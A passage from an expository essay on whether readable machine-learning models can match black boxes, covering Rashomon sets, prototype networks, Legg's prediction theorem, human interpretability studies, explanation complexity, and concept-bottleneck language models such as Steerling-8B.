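According to Rudin, three rules are enough because many different models predict about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. She doesn't attribute this to crime having simple causes. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

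Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a model class $\mathcal{F}$ as

$$R(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}.$$

Here $\hat{L}(f)$ is the loss of model $f$ on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the best model in the class, and $\theta$ is the chosen margin. If the best model is wrong on 30% of the records and the margin is two percentage points, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong on at most 32%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

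Semenova and colleagues first treat the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 500 has only about a 0.7% chance of missing all the good ones. If just one is good, that chance rises to 99.5%. They acknowledge that this assumption is artificial, because nobody picks simple models at random.

Their second argument instead requires every good complex model to have a simple model close to it. Suppose a large random forest is wrong on 30.5% of the records, and a small tree makes the same prediction as the forest on 99% of them. The tree can be wrong on at most 31.5%, so it belongs to the Rashomon set too. A large set can contain many separate neighborhoods like this, each with at least one simple model.

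The conclusion therefore depends on whether small models can be nearly as accurate as good complex ones. They can't for the parity of 20 switches, where even a tree with 1,000 leaves is barely better than guessing. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify on real data.

They looked for indirect evidence in 38 public tabular datasets. On each, they trained five kinds of model, including logistic regression, single decision trees and boosted trees, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven. Wherever the ratio was large, the five methods performed within about five percentage points of each other. They sometimes performed equally well when the ratio was small, too.

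A "large" ratio here was only about one tree in $10^{39}$ or $10^{40}$. Much of this rarity comes from the leaf labels, because a full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves and therefore $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, ways to label them yes or no. The five-point range is also wide, since many banks and hospitals would care about a much smaller difference. Still, the pattern suggests an easy test. If several very different methods give similar results, it is probably worth searching for a readable model.

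### How noise enlarges the set

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace large Rashomon sets to randomness in the outcomes. Two people can have identical records, yet only one is arrested again, perhaps because the other found a job. No model that uses only those records can predict both outcomes correctly.

Suppose that without noise a complex model is wrong on 2% of cases and a simple one on 6%. Now flip each outcome with probability 30%. A model whose original error rate was $e$ has a new error rate of

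$$0.7e + 0.3(1-e) = 0.3 + 0.4e.$$

The complex model is now wrong on 30.8% of cases and the simple one on 32.4%. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1.6, so with a margin of two points, the simple model is now in the Rashomon set.

Noise also makes error rates harder to measure. In a test on 1,000 records, it raises the standard error of the complex model's error rate from 0.4 to 1.5 points. Semenova and colleagues argue that this extra variance makes results on the training data a worse guide to new cases. Analysts who check their models on held-out data notice the problem and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that class perform well, so an even simpler model is more likely to be accurate enough.

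In their experiments, cross-validation did select shallower trees as they added noise to four datasets. They also flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the good trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose as they flipped more outcomes.

The good models can also differ more from one another. If the best model's error rate is $\hat{L}$, the average disagreement between the different sets of predictions that good models make is at most

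$$2(\hat{L}+\theta)\,(1-\hat{L}-\theta) + 2\theta.$$

With a margin of one point, this upper bound allows disagreement on 7.8% of the records when the best model is wrong on 2%, and on 44.8% when it is wrong on 30%. Semenova and colleagues have no matching lower bound, and they say the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

In the numerical example, noise reduces the complex model's advantage to 1.6 points, which an analyst could easily detect with a million records. The amount of noise also depends on what the table records. Whether a patient returns to hospital may look largely random given ten columns, but less so given the doctor's notes. A network that uses the notes could predict readmission more accurately than any model limited to the table.

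### Loans, and Rudin's own exceptions

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data for a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accuracy of seven kinds of model on the data's 23 columns ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for a readable additive model that first combines related columns into subscores. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%. The standard deviations were about two points, so the order means little, but the network had no visible advantage. A tree with seven leaves reached about 72%, and so did an additive model with 11 columns and no interactions.

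These models used the data in different ways. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled an outside estimate of credit risk, the loss rose by 18% for boosted trees but 1% for the additive model with subscores. Scrambling the number of recent credit inquiries raised it by 1% for the trees and 8% for the additive model. So a reader of one accurate model learns how that model reaches its predictions, but not necessarily what causes defaults. Having many accurate models also lets people choose by preference. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) prepared 92 additive models of comparable accuracy for bike-rental demand, and tailoring the choice to each user led to different models for different people.

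Rudin and colleagues recommend readable models by default for many high-stakes decisions with noisy outcomes. They make exceptions where a model is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason, or where building a readable one is impractical. They also note that the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well, can be tiny when a complicated function determines the outcome without noise. This helps explain why a black box is harder to approximate than to replace. The black box always gives the same output for the same record, so an explanation has to fit a complicated function exactly, while a readable replacement only has to predict noisy outcomes as well as the black box does.

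In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates the claim more narrowly, arguing that accuracy and simplicity do not conflict when outcomes are noisy. Breiman believed in 2001 that the two usually conflict. Rudin replies that he was probably thinking only of linear models and the greedily built trees of CART, his 1984 program, whereas she also counts additive models and optimized trees as simple. Bruce Hoadley of FICO, one of Breiman's critics at the time, had found that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this result an exception.

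Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language. She classes both as problems without noise, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. That description fits labeling images but not predicting the next word of a text. Many words can follow the same opening, so the task is noisy by her own definition, yet networks are far ahead at it. Noise alone is therefore not enough to make simple models competitive. Language models train on so much text that random variation gives their designers much less reason to simplify, and small models of raw words probably can't predict nearly as well as the best networks.

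### Meaningful columns take work

A common objection is that the accuracy of readable models depends on people who have already turned raw information into useful variables. For example, "number of prior offenses" condenses a long criminal record into one number. If experts have done the hard part, a short rule list gets credit for their work. Rudin accepts that readable models often need more expert knowledge and computing time than black boxes, but she replies that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time.

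She also argues that the work can improve accuracy, based on a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The records went back to the 1890s and were full of errors. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, Rudin recalls that the power company's staff objected when a model depended on the number of neutral cables, and their objection exposed a flaw in the database. This shows what people who read a model can contribute, although a simple ranking of the columns that a black box used most might also have revealed the dependence on cables.

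A column can have a name and still be hard to understand. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's "character" score is too low. The rule is short, but the applicant learns little from it unless the bank explains how it measures character. The researchers asked people to rate how well they understood each column in two tables, then selected the ten most useful columns and kept the five that people understood best. Classification accuracy remained high, so at least on those tables the clearer columns contained enough information.

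Some philosophers question whether readability is worth so much effort. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that scientists can trust an opaque method without understanding it if other methods independently check its results. For example, astronomers can reconstruct the same image with several algorithms. Parole decisions are harder to check this way because the outcome takes years, and if the court keeps someone in prison, nobody learns whether that person would have committed another crime.

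### Prototype networks for images

Raw pixels include no meaningful feature like "number of prior offenses", so for images Rudin doesn't use short rules or small sums over the inputs. Instead, she worked with Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues on prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images.

The designers start with an ordinary deep network for images and add a prototype layer near the end. During training, this layer selects patches of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head or feathers of a blue jay. The network also learns a measure of similarity between patches. To classify a new photograph, it finds the part that best matches each prototype $k$ and computes a similarity $s_k$. The score for species $c$ is a weighted sum,

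$$\text{score}_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, s_k,$$

and the species with the highest score is the prediction. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the network displays matching patches for the head, the throat, the feathers, and the abdomen and leg.

The similarities and weights that a prototype network displays are the numbers that determine its prediction, which is not true of a saliency map. Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, though harder to train. Her group built one for mammograms and adapted the design to brain recordings of critically ill patients. She told Quanta Magazine that these are still highly complex neural networks.

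A person can read the final sum like an additive model, with similarities in place of inputs such as age or blood pressure. But the layers that turn pixels into features are as opaque as before, and so is the similarity measure computed from those features. Unlike the units in a concept bottleneck, the prototypes have no names, so a person has to guess what two matching patches have in common.

Seeing a prototype's patch can be enough to catch some errors. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on the images, which indicated the type of machine. If a patch containing that word became a prototype, a radiologist would notice it immediately. Errors are harder to catch when the patch shows a bird's throat, because the match could depend on color, texture, shape or the blurred leaves behind it. Rudin's criticism of saliency maps applies here too,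 because the patch shows where the evidence is but not which of its properties the network used.

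## The view that a large structured model would be no easier to read

The fourth view of the shortfall is that a structured model large enough to match a deep network would be no easier to read than the network it replaced, because almost all of its parts would lack names, like the prototypes in Rudin's image networks.

### What the labels contribute

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) starts with a familiar causal graph. The season affects how often it rains and how often people run their sprinklers. Rain and sprinklers both make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Wentworth argues that much of the graph's apparent clarity comes from its labels. The calculations use only the arrows and the probabilities, so replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would leave every answer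 the same. The same five-node graph could also describe sleep. The season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, both affect how well someone sleeps, and sleep affects how much they get done the next day.

People name the variables when they draw a graph by hand, but a program that learns hidden variables from data only numbers them. Someone then has to find out what each one corresponds to in the world. Wentworth thinks this is what interpretability is about, and that it is as hard for a node in a graph as for a neuron in a network. Even if a programmer has labeled a node "tree", nobody can easily check that it reliably represents trees. He suggests that we may be lucky that networks are winning, because unlabeled neurons make it obvious that we don't know what they represent.

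The clinic example has the same weakness. Suppose a program learns the circuit for fever and cough from records that never mention flu. A doctor might call one of the hidden states "flu", but the circuit's numbers would be identical if that state were a mixture of several infections.

Wentworth's argument is weaker for measured inputs. The age curve in an additive model is about age, because the hospital recorded age in that column. Tables consist mostly of such columns, but models of text and images need many learned variables between the raw data and the prediction, which have no labels.

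People can try to label learned variables afterwards, but the labels may depend on the examples they use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labeled 123 neurons of a scene-recognition network by finding the concept whose presence in a set of annotated photographs best matched each neuron's activity. They did this with two different sets of photographs, and 60 of the neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labeled a pool-table detector with one set and a horse detector with the other. Labeling the numbered states of a large circuit this way would probably lead to the same problem.

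### Five parameters or a trillion

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. He asked readers to imagine that a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 unlabeled parameters and a network needs 5,000. The program is then clearly easier to read. With a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the ratio is the same, but nobody can read either model. Byrnes would have preferred the weaker claim that systems built on logic or probability can be "giant inscrutable messes too". He thinks people judge these systems by today's examples, which have a handful of meaningful parameters, and that a version with human-level abilities would have billions of unlabeled nodes that a program inferred from data.

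He expects so many nodes because the world is complicated, and changing the notation doesn't reduce the number of facts a model has to hold. In the discussion of Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), he asks whether an AI's programmers would write facts such as "tires are usually black" directly into its source code. If they did, the enormous number of facts would make the code extremely complicated. If they didn't, the code would have to define a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the trained model still wasn't readable.

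This is a good argument that a capable model must be large. Whether it must also be disorganized is a separate question, which some people have tried to answer with a theorem about prediction.

### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studied programs that read the beginning of an infinite sequence of bits and predict the next bit. The complexity $K(\omega)$ of a sequence $\omega$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The complexity $K(p)$ of a predictor $p$ is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg put no limit on the predictor's computing time, memory or data.

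He proved that if a computable predictor $p$ learns every computable sequence of complexity at most $n$, then

$$K(p) > n - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$ or $p$. To learn everything up to a million bits of complexity, a predictor must itself have about a million bits of complexity.

The proof constructs a sequence that defeats the predictor. A short program runs $p$, outputs the opposite of its first prediction, feeds that bit back to $p$, outputs the opposite of its second prediction, and so on. For example, if $p$ starts with 0 and afterwards always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the program outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. Since $p$ is wrong at every step, it never learns this sequence $\omega$, which must therefore have complexity greater than $n$. But the program that generates $\omega$ consists only of $p$ and a few instructions for flipping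 its output, so

$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c.$$

Legg notes that probabilistic predictors don't escape, because a similar program can keep them from doing noticeably better than chance.

The bound is nearly tight. Legg describes a predictor that runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side and copies one whose output matches the data so far. To avoid waiting forever for programs that get stuck, it stores the number of programs that never stop producing output. The method is short enough to describe in a paragraph, and a person could follow every step. But nearly all of the predictor's complexity is in the stored number, which is about $n$ bits long, and a person would learn nothing from looking at it.

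Two other results in the paper limit what the theorem implies about real models. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. More importantly, only sequences that are almost impossible to compute require a complex predictor. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th bit some program can produce in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$. Any data source that a computer could simulate in practice meets this condition.

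But that short predictor is too slow to use. After 100 bits it has to run about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each, or roughly $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps in total. A usable model avoids this work by storing what it has already learned. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time, but under such a measure a predictor could be complex by being slow instead of long. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a practical model of the world needs a trillion parameters. Byrnes's informal argument about tires supports that claim better.

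Legg also proved that above some level of complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, no one can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. This result covers only one extremely general ability, so people may still be able to prove narrower facts about a large model.

### From a simple start to noise

Wyeth uses Legg's theorem to argue that a learner can start out simple but won't stay simple if it becomes powerful. The algorithm that trains a Transformer is fairly short. But people value the trained model, which can pick up new patterns from the text in front of it and is highly complicated. Wyeth adds that data compressed as far as possible look like noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. He therefore expects a mind full of well-compressed knowledge to look like noise from outside.

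Wyeth therefore thinks that a short and elegant starting program offers little assurance of safety once it has turned itself into noise. Knowing what the program optimizes may not help much either. We know that the first stage of training a language model minimizes its loss on the next token, but the trained model may optimize for something else. Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation" and still expects a deeper theory of intelligence to produce somewhat more elegant and much safer algorithms.

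The point about compression doesn't show that complex knowledge has to be unreadable. A compressed encyclopedia also looks like noise, but anyone can unpack it and read the articles. By Legg's measure, the compressed and unpacked copies have almost the same complexity, because a short program converts one into the other. The measure therefore can't distinguish a readable model from an unreadable one that contains the same knowledge.

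### Reading one module at a time

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis relies on this difference between complexity and disorder. He points out that Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in their head, but people can use it because they only look up the parts they need. He wants to build a world model that people could read the way programmers read a vast codebase, studying one module at a time and following its references to others.

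People already understand complicated things this way. They explain the body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues, and tissues in terms of cells, and each step is simple enough to fit in working memory. Ruthenis concludes that the world has a modular structure, which a learning program could find too. He offers people's world models as proof that a powerful model can be readable, though he acknowledges that some parts of them may be accessible only to intuition. For example, most people recognize a friend's face without being able to explain how. This exception matters because structured models have also struggled with images.

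Modules would make it much easier to find one part of a large model than to check every part. Suppose a model has a billion parts, and each module contains seven smaller ones. Eleven levels of modules are enough to hold every part, so a reader who knows what to look for can reach any of them after reading about 77 short descriptions. Reading every part, at one per second, would take 32 years. An inspector who wants to confirm that no part does anything dangerous would have to trust the descriptions of most modules, and Wentworth's objection to labels applies to those descriptions too.

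A learned model also may not be organized into clear modules. Ruthenis proposes to search for the shortest description of a large body of data in a language that people can read, such as Python. He expects this description to be well organized, because it would define each recurring pattern only once. He also expects the search to avoid neural networks, because every weight would add to the length. But a large, readable Python program can often be replaced by a shorter one that consists of a brief unpacking routine and a long string of compressed data. Ruthenis does expect the pressure to be brief to make the description somewhat messy, and he thinks practical adjustments could reduce this.

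Ruthenis has not built such a system. He considers the theory of how to learn abstractions well developed, but has only preliminary ideas about how a program could divide raw data into suitable datasets. One commenter objected that the plan seems to need a revolution in program induction, the field that tries to learn programs from examples. The commenter added that researchers in the field have been suggesting modular representations for decades. Ruthenis replied that he intends to use different tools. For now, the best evidence that something so large can be readable is human knowledge and human-written software, but people organized both for other people.

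### How much people can follow

Experiments with much smaller models show that a few more inputs can make a model hard to read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to guess what prices a linear model would predict for New York apartments. Some people saw a model with two inputs and its coefficients, some saw one with eight, and others saw only the inputs and predictions. On typical apartments, all versions gave the same rounded predictions. People who saw two coefficients guessed best, while those who saw eight did worse than people who saw none.

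Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at catching a mistake. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see this coefficient corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The difference nearly disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out the strange layout, so the extra numbers had probably distracted people from it. Across four experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no sign that a simple, visible model made people more willing to follow good predictions.

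Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 people work out the predictions of decision trees, logistic regressions and tiny neural networks by hand. People took longer and were less accurate when a prediction required more operations. The largest networks had only three units in their hidden layer, but were still too hard for the participants.

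The operation count depends on the length of the path to one prediction, which can be short even in a very large model. In an example from Slack and colleagues, reaching an answer five levels down a tree takes 17 operations and reaching one ten levels down takes 32, or three more per level. At that rate, a prediction from a balanced tree with a million leaves, which is about 20 levels deep, takes only 62. A patient person could check such a prediction without knowing what the rest of the tree does.

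Longer models don't always cause more errors. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested rule sets of two, five and ten lines that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line added about one second to response times, and each newly defined concept added about six. Length had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

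One of their results appears to count against Ruthenis's view. When a combination of conditions appeared several times, the researchers either repeated it in full or defined it once under a name. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower with the named version, even though its lines were simpler. This is a small-scale test of modularity, but not a very fair one, because each name appeared only twice after its definition and the questions required people to use every concept, so the names saved little reading. In a large codebase, programmers may use a function thousands of times and can often ignore what is inside it.

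The number of parts is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) showed 57 people curves from additive models and asked how demanding the curves were to read. The number of peaks and dips in a curve explained 86.4% of the variance in the ratings. For explanations of image classifiers, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognized 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation used eight concepts, and 57% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32. A 2018 review, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, calls the evidence on model size and interpretability limited and conflicting.

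Accurate models can be far larger than anything in these experiments. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes an ensemble of 500 boosted trees that predicts household income from survey answers. The ensemble explains 55% of the variance in new cases, compared with 28% for a single readable tree. Written out in full, it has 32,000 rules. If a reader took a second per rule, as in the study by Lage and colleagues, answering one question would take about nine hours, though nobody knows whether that rate would hold beyond ten lines.

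These studies are good evidence that people can't absorb a large, flat list of terms. They are much weaker evidence about what a team of specialists could understand after months with a well-organized model and search tools, since most participants were members of the public who worked for a few minutes. Some developers of networks with concept layers even claim that readability improves with size, which none of these experiments tested.

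### What a computer can explain

People can use a program to answer specific questions about a large model, so they don't have to read it unaided. The form of the model affects how hard those questions are to answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs: a decision diagram, which is a tree whose branches may merge and which never tests the same input twice on a path; a weighted sum with a cut-off; and a neural network. In the table, "fast" means in time polynomial in the size of the model.

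| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some facts fixed, how many completions give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

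$\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. The network is never easier than the other two models, but neither of those is always easier than the other.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if an applicant scores at least 9, and five yes-or-no facts are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. An applicant with all five scores 15. The two largest facts guarantee approval because they add up to 9, and losing both is the smallest change that would reverse the decision. For any weighted sum, a program can find the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, and the smallest change that reverses it, by ranking the facts. Counting how many of the 32 possible applicants would get a loan (13) is harder, because many different combinations can reach 9. With many facts and large weights, no fast exact method exists under standard assumptions, though Barceló and colleagues note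 that a fast method can approximate the count for a weighted sum but not for a network.

For a decision diagram, finding the smallest change takes one pass from the leaves upward. This is practical even with millions of tests, so size alone doesn't prevent such questions from being answered, which is a real advantage over networks. But an exact answer can be useless to a person. For the diagram that computes the parity of 20 switches with 39 tests, the smallest set of switch settings that determines the output is always all 20. In a model of raw images, the answer might be a list of several hundred pixels.

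Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and explanations of single predictions, and don't measure human understanding. An NP-complete question may be easy to answer for most of the models people train. They also found that, under a standard type of assumption, networks with more layers are harder to explain in this sense, for example networks with 36 layers compared with 6.

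Additive models can be hard to explain too. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if every input has only a few possible values, a program can quickly find the smallest set of facts that settles a decision. It tries each value to find the highest and lowest points of each input's curve. If the inputs are continuous and a small neural network computes each curve, even checking whether a given set of facts settles the decision is coNP-hard. This check is easy if the curves are cubic splines, the traditional smooth curves.

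Questions about a model's overall behavior can be hard to answer even when the model only adds up points and compares the total with a cut-off. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether race ever affects a bank's decisions. If race is worth one point and every other fact is worth a whole number of points, race matters only when the other facts add up to exactly one less than the cut-off. Finding out whether any combination of facts gives that total is a classic hard problem, and Bassan and colleagues prove that checking whether an input is redundant is coNP-complete even when each input has only a few possible values. In practice, an auditor who saw a point for race would object without solving that problem. In a model with millions of unnamed learned variables, the auditor would first have to find out which ones represented race.

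## The view that readable parts can be built into networks

The fifth view of the shortfall is that developers can name some of the variables inside a deep network before training, which would make the auditor's task easier. The network can still learn from raw text and images, and people can read the named variables. How much this helps depends on whether the names are accurate and how much of the network's computation passes through those variables.

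### The concept bottleneck

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the best-known design, the concept bottleneck, in 2020. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. A concept encoder, usually a deep network, turns the raw input into scores for named concepts. A task predictor then computes the answer from those scores alone.

For a chest X-ray, the concepts might be fluid in the lungs, $c_1$, and an enlarged heart, $c_2$, and the score for heart failure might be $2c_1 + 3c_2$. If the encoder sets $c_2$ to 0.9 and a radiologist can see that the heart's size is normal, she can change $c_2$ to 0, which lowers the score by 2.7. Training such a model requires images labeled with both the concepts and the diagnosis.

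A bottleneck loses accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Suppose two equally common bird species differ only in leg color, and the list has no entry for legs. No task predictor can then be right on more than half of these birds, though an ordinary network could use the legs directly. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, put this in terms of information. If $X$ is the input, $C$ the concept scores, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, then

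$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;X).$$

The first inequality reflects the loss from a task predictor too simple to use everything in the scores, and the second reflects the loss from missing concepts.

De Santis and colleagues address the limits of a simple predictor by learning several simple formulas and a selector that picks one for each input. They report that such mixtures can match black-box accuracy on their benchmarks. With linear formulas and $n$ concepts, their bound on the worst error shrinks as $M^{-2/n}$ for $M$ formulas. Halving the bound therefore takes $2^{n/2}$ times as many formulas, which is four times as many for four concepts and 1,024 times as many for 20. The selector is a network that reads the raw input, so with eight formulas, its choice can pass on up to three bits of information that are not in the concept scores.

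The other problem is leakage, in which a concept score contains information that its label doesn't cover. Suppose the encoder scores "long beak" at 0.90 for one species and 0.95 for another, although both have long beaks. A person reads both scores as "yes", but a predictor with a cut-off of 0.925 can use them to tell the species apart. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" score that also contains information about gender. The score does drive the prediction, so the explanation is numerically correct, but the score's label is incomplete.

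Koh and colleagues addressed this by training the task predictor on the human labels, which are only 0 or 1, so it never learns to decode small differences. This protects the meaning of the scores but doesn't solve the problem of missing concepts. De Santis and colleagues note that some later designs deliberately leak extra information from the input, which makes them more accurate but makes the meanings less clear.

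### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Guide Labs develops interpretable language models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work. Its Steerling-8B (2026) has 8 billion parameters, and Barbiero and colleagues call it the largest concept-based model currently available. It is a diffusion language model, which means it learns by restoring tokens hidden during training. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in several positions at once.

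Guide Labs built a list of concepts with a pipeline called Atlas, because none existed for text on this scale. The pipeline extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into 33,732 concepts, from broad topics such as politics to tones such as sarcasm. An annotator model then labeled about 11 billion passages. Each label shows that a concept occurs in a passage, but not which tokens express it.

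To test some of the names, Guide Labs showed annotators only a list of characteristic words for each of 100 concepts. The annotators rated the list as a recognizable concept in 55% of their responses. Other annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar concepts 2.72 or less. The Atlas names therefore fit the word lists fairly well, but these ratings don't measure whether the variables inside Steerling-8B fit the names.

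At each position, a Transformer with 32 layers produces a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes $h$ straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B first divides it into three channels:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Here $k_i$ is the score of a labeled concept and $K_i$ is its direction, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The unknown channel has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels, and the model develops them during training. The residual is whatever remains of $h$. The output layer gives each possible token $y$ a score by multiplying $h$ by a fixed list of weights $W_y$, so the token's score splits in the same way:

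$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$, and the weights for the token "risk" are $(1, 2)$. The token's score is then $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$. With invented concept scores and directions, the split could be:

| Part | Share of the hidden state | Contribution to "risk" |
|---|---|---|
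| Known: danger | 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| Known: investing | 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| Unknown: no. 4,071 | 0.8 × (1, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.4) | 1.6 |
| Residual | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.6 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 5.0 |

If someone removes the danger concept at this last step and leaves the other parts alone, the score falls by exactly 1.8.

But the contributions add up to exactly 5 only because the residual is whatever the concepts leave over. They would still add up to 5 with random directions for the concepts, or with directions that researchers fitted to an ordinary network after training. Only training can make the named parts meaningful. Steerling-8B adds three losses to the usual one for predicting tokens. One trains it to detect the labeled concepts, one trains it to reconstruct the rest of $h$ from unknown concepts, and one penalizes correlations between the known and unknown channels.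 Training also deletes the residual at random, 10% of the time at first and 30% in the final stage, so that the model relies on it less.

To limit leakage, the training program often replaces the model's own concept scores with the Atlas labels. Guide Labs compared two schedules for this on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. One kept making the replacement half the time, and the other phased it out. Both models predicted text equally well. A language model then rated how well the tokens each concept promotes matched the concept's name. The first model reached about 3.7 out of 5, while the second stalled near 2.6. So a network's concepts can match their names poorly without making its text predictions worse, and benchmark scores wouldn't reveal the problem. Steerling-8B ended at 3.77, after a final stage that phased the labels out.

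### The scaling sweeps

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small penalty that doesn't grow with the model. Ismail and Adebayo co-founded Guide Labs, whose later sweeps are the main evidence for this claim. The sweeps cover four families of models: ordinary next-token models, diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept channels. For each family, Guide Labs chose four compute budgets, trained four to six sizes of model at each budget, and estimated the lowest loss achievable at that budget. It then fitted the curve $L = aC^{\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute.

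| Family | Exponent $\alpha$ | Cut in loss from ten times the compute | Estimated lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 13% | 1.86 nats |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 15% | 1.19 nats |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% | 2.66 nats |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% | 1.94 nats |

Guide Labs concludes that the concept channels shift the exponents by a small, fixed amount for each type of model, and that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. It is hard to believe the numbers taken literally, which would have the models with concepts improving faster and eventually overtaking the ordinary ones. The last column estimates how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect model, and adding a concept layer can't make English more predictable.

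Guide Labs attributes the steeper curves to the fixed size of the concept library. The concept channels make up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore do badly for their size, and their curves look steeper as this share shrinks. This is plausible, but it means that the sweeps mostly measured small models outgrowing this disadvantage, so we can't tell from them whether a constant gap remains in large models. Adding concepts also had opposite effects on how the best model size grows with compute. It raised the fitted exponent from 0.528 to 0.621 for next-token models, but lowered it from 0.632 to 0.503 for diffusion models. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the first change would nearly double the recommended size and the second would cut it by more than half.

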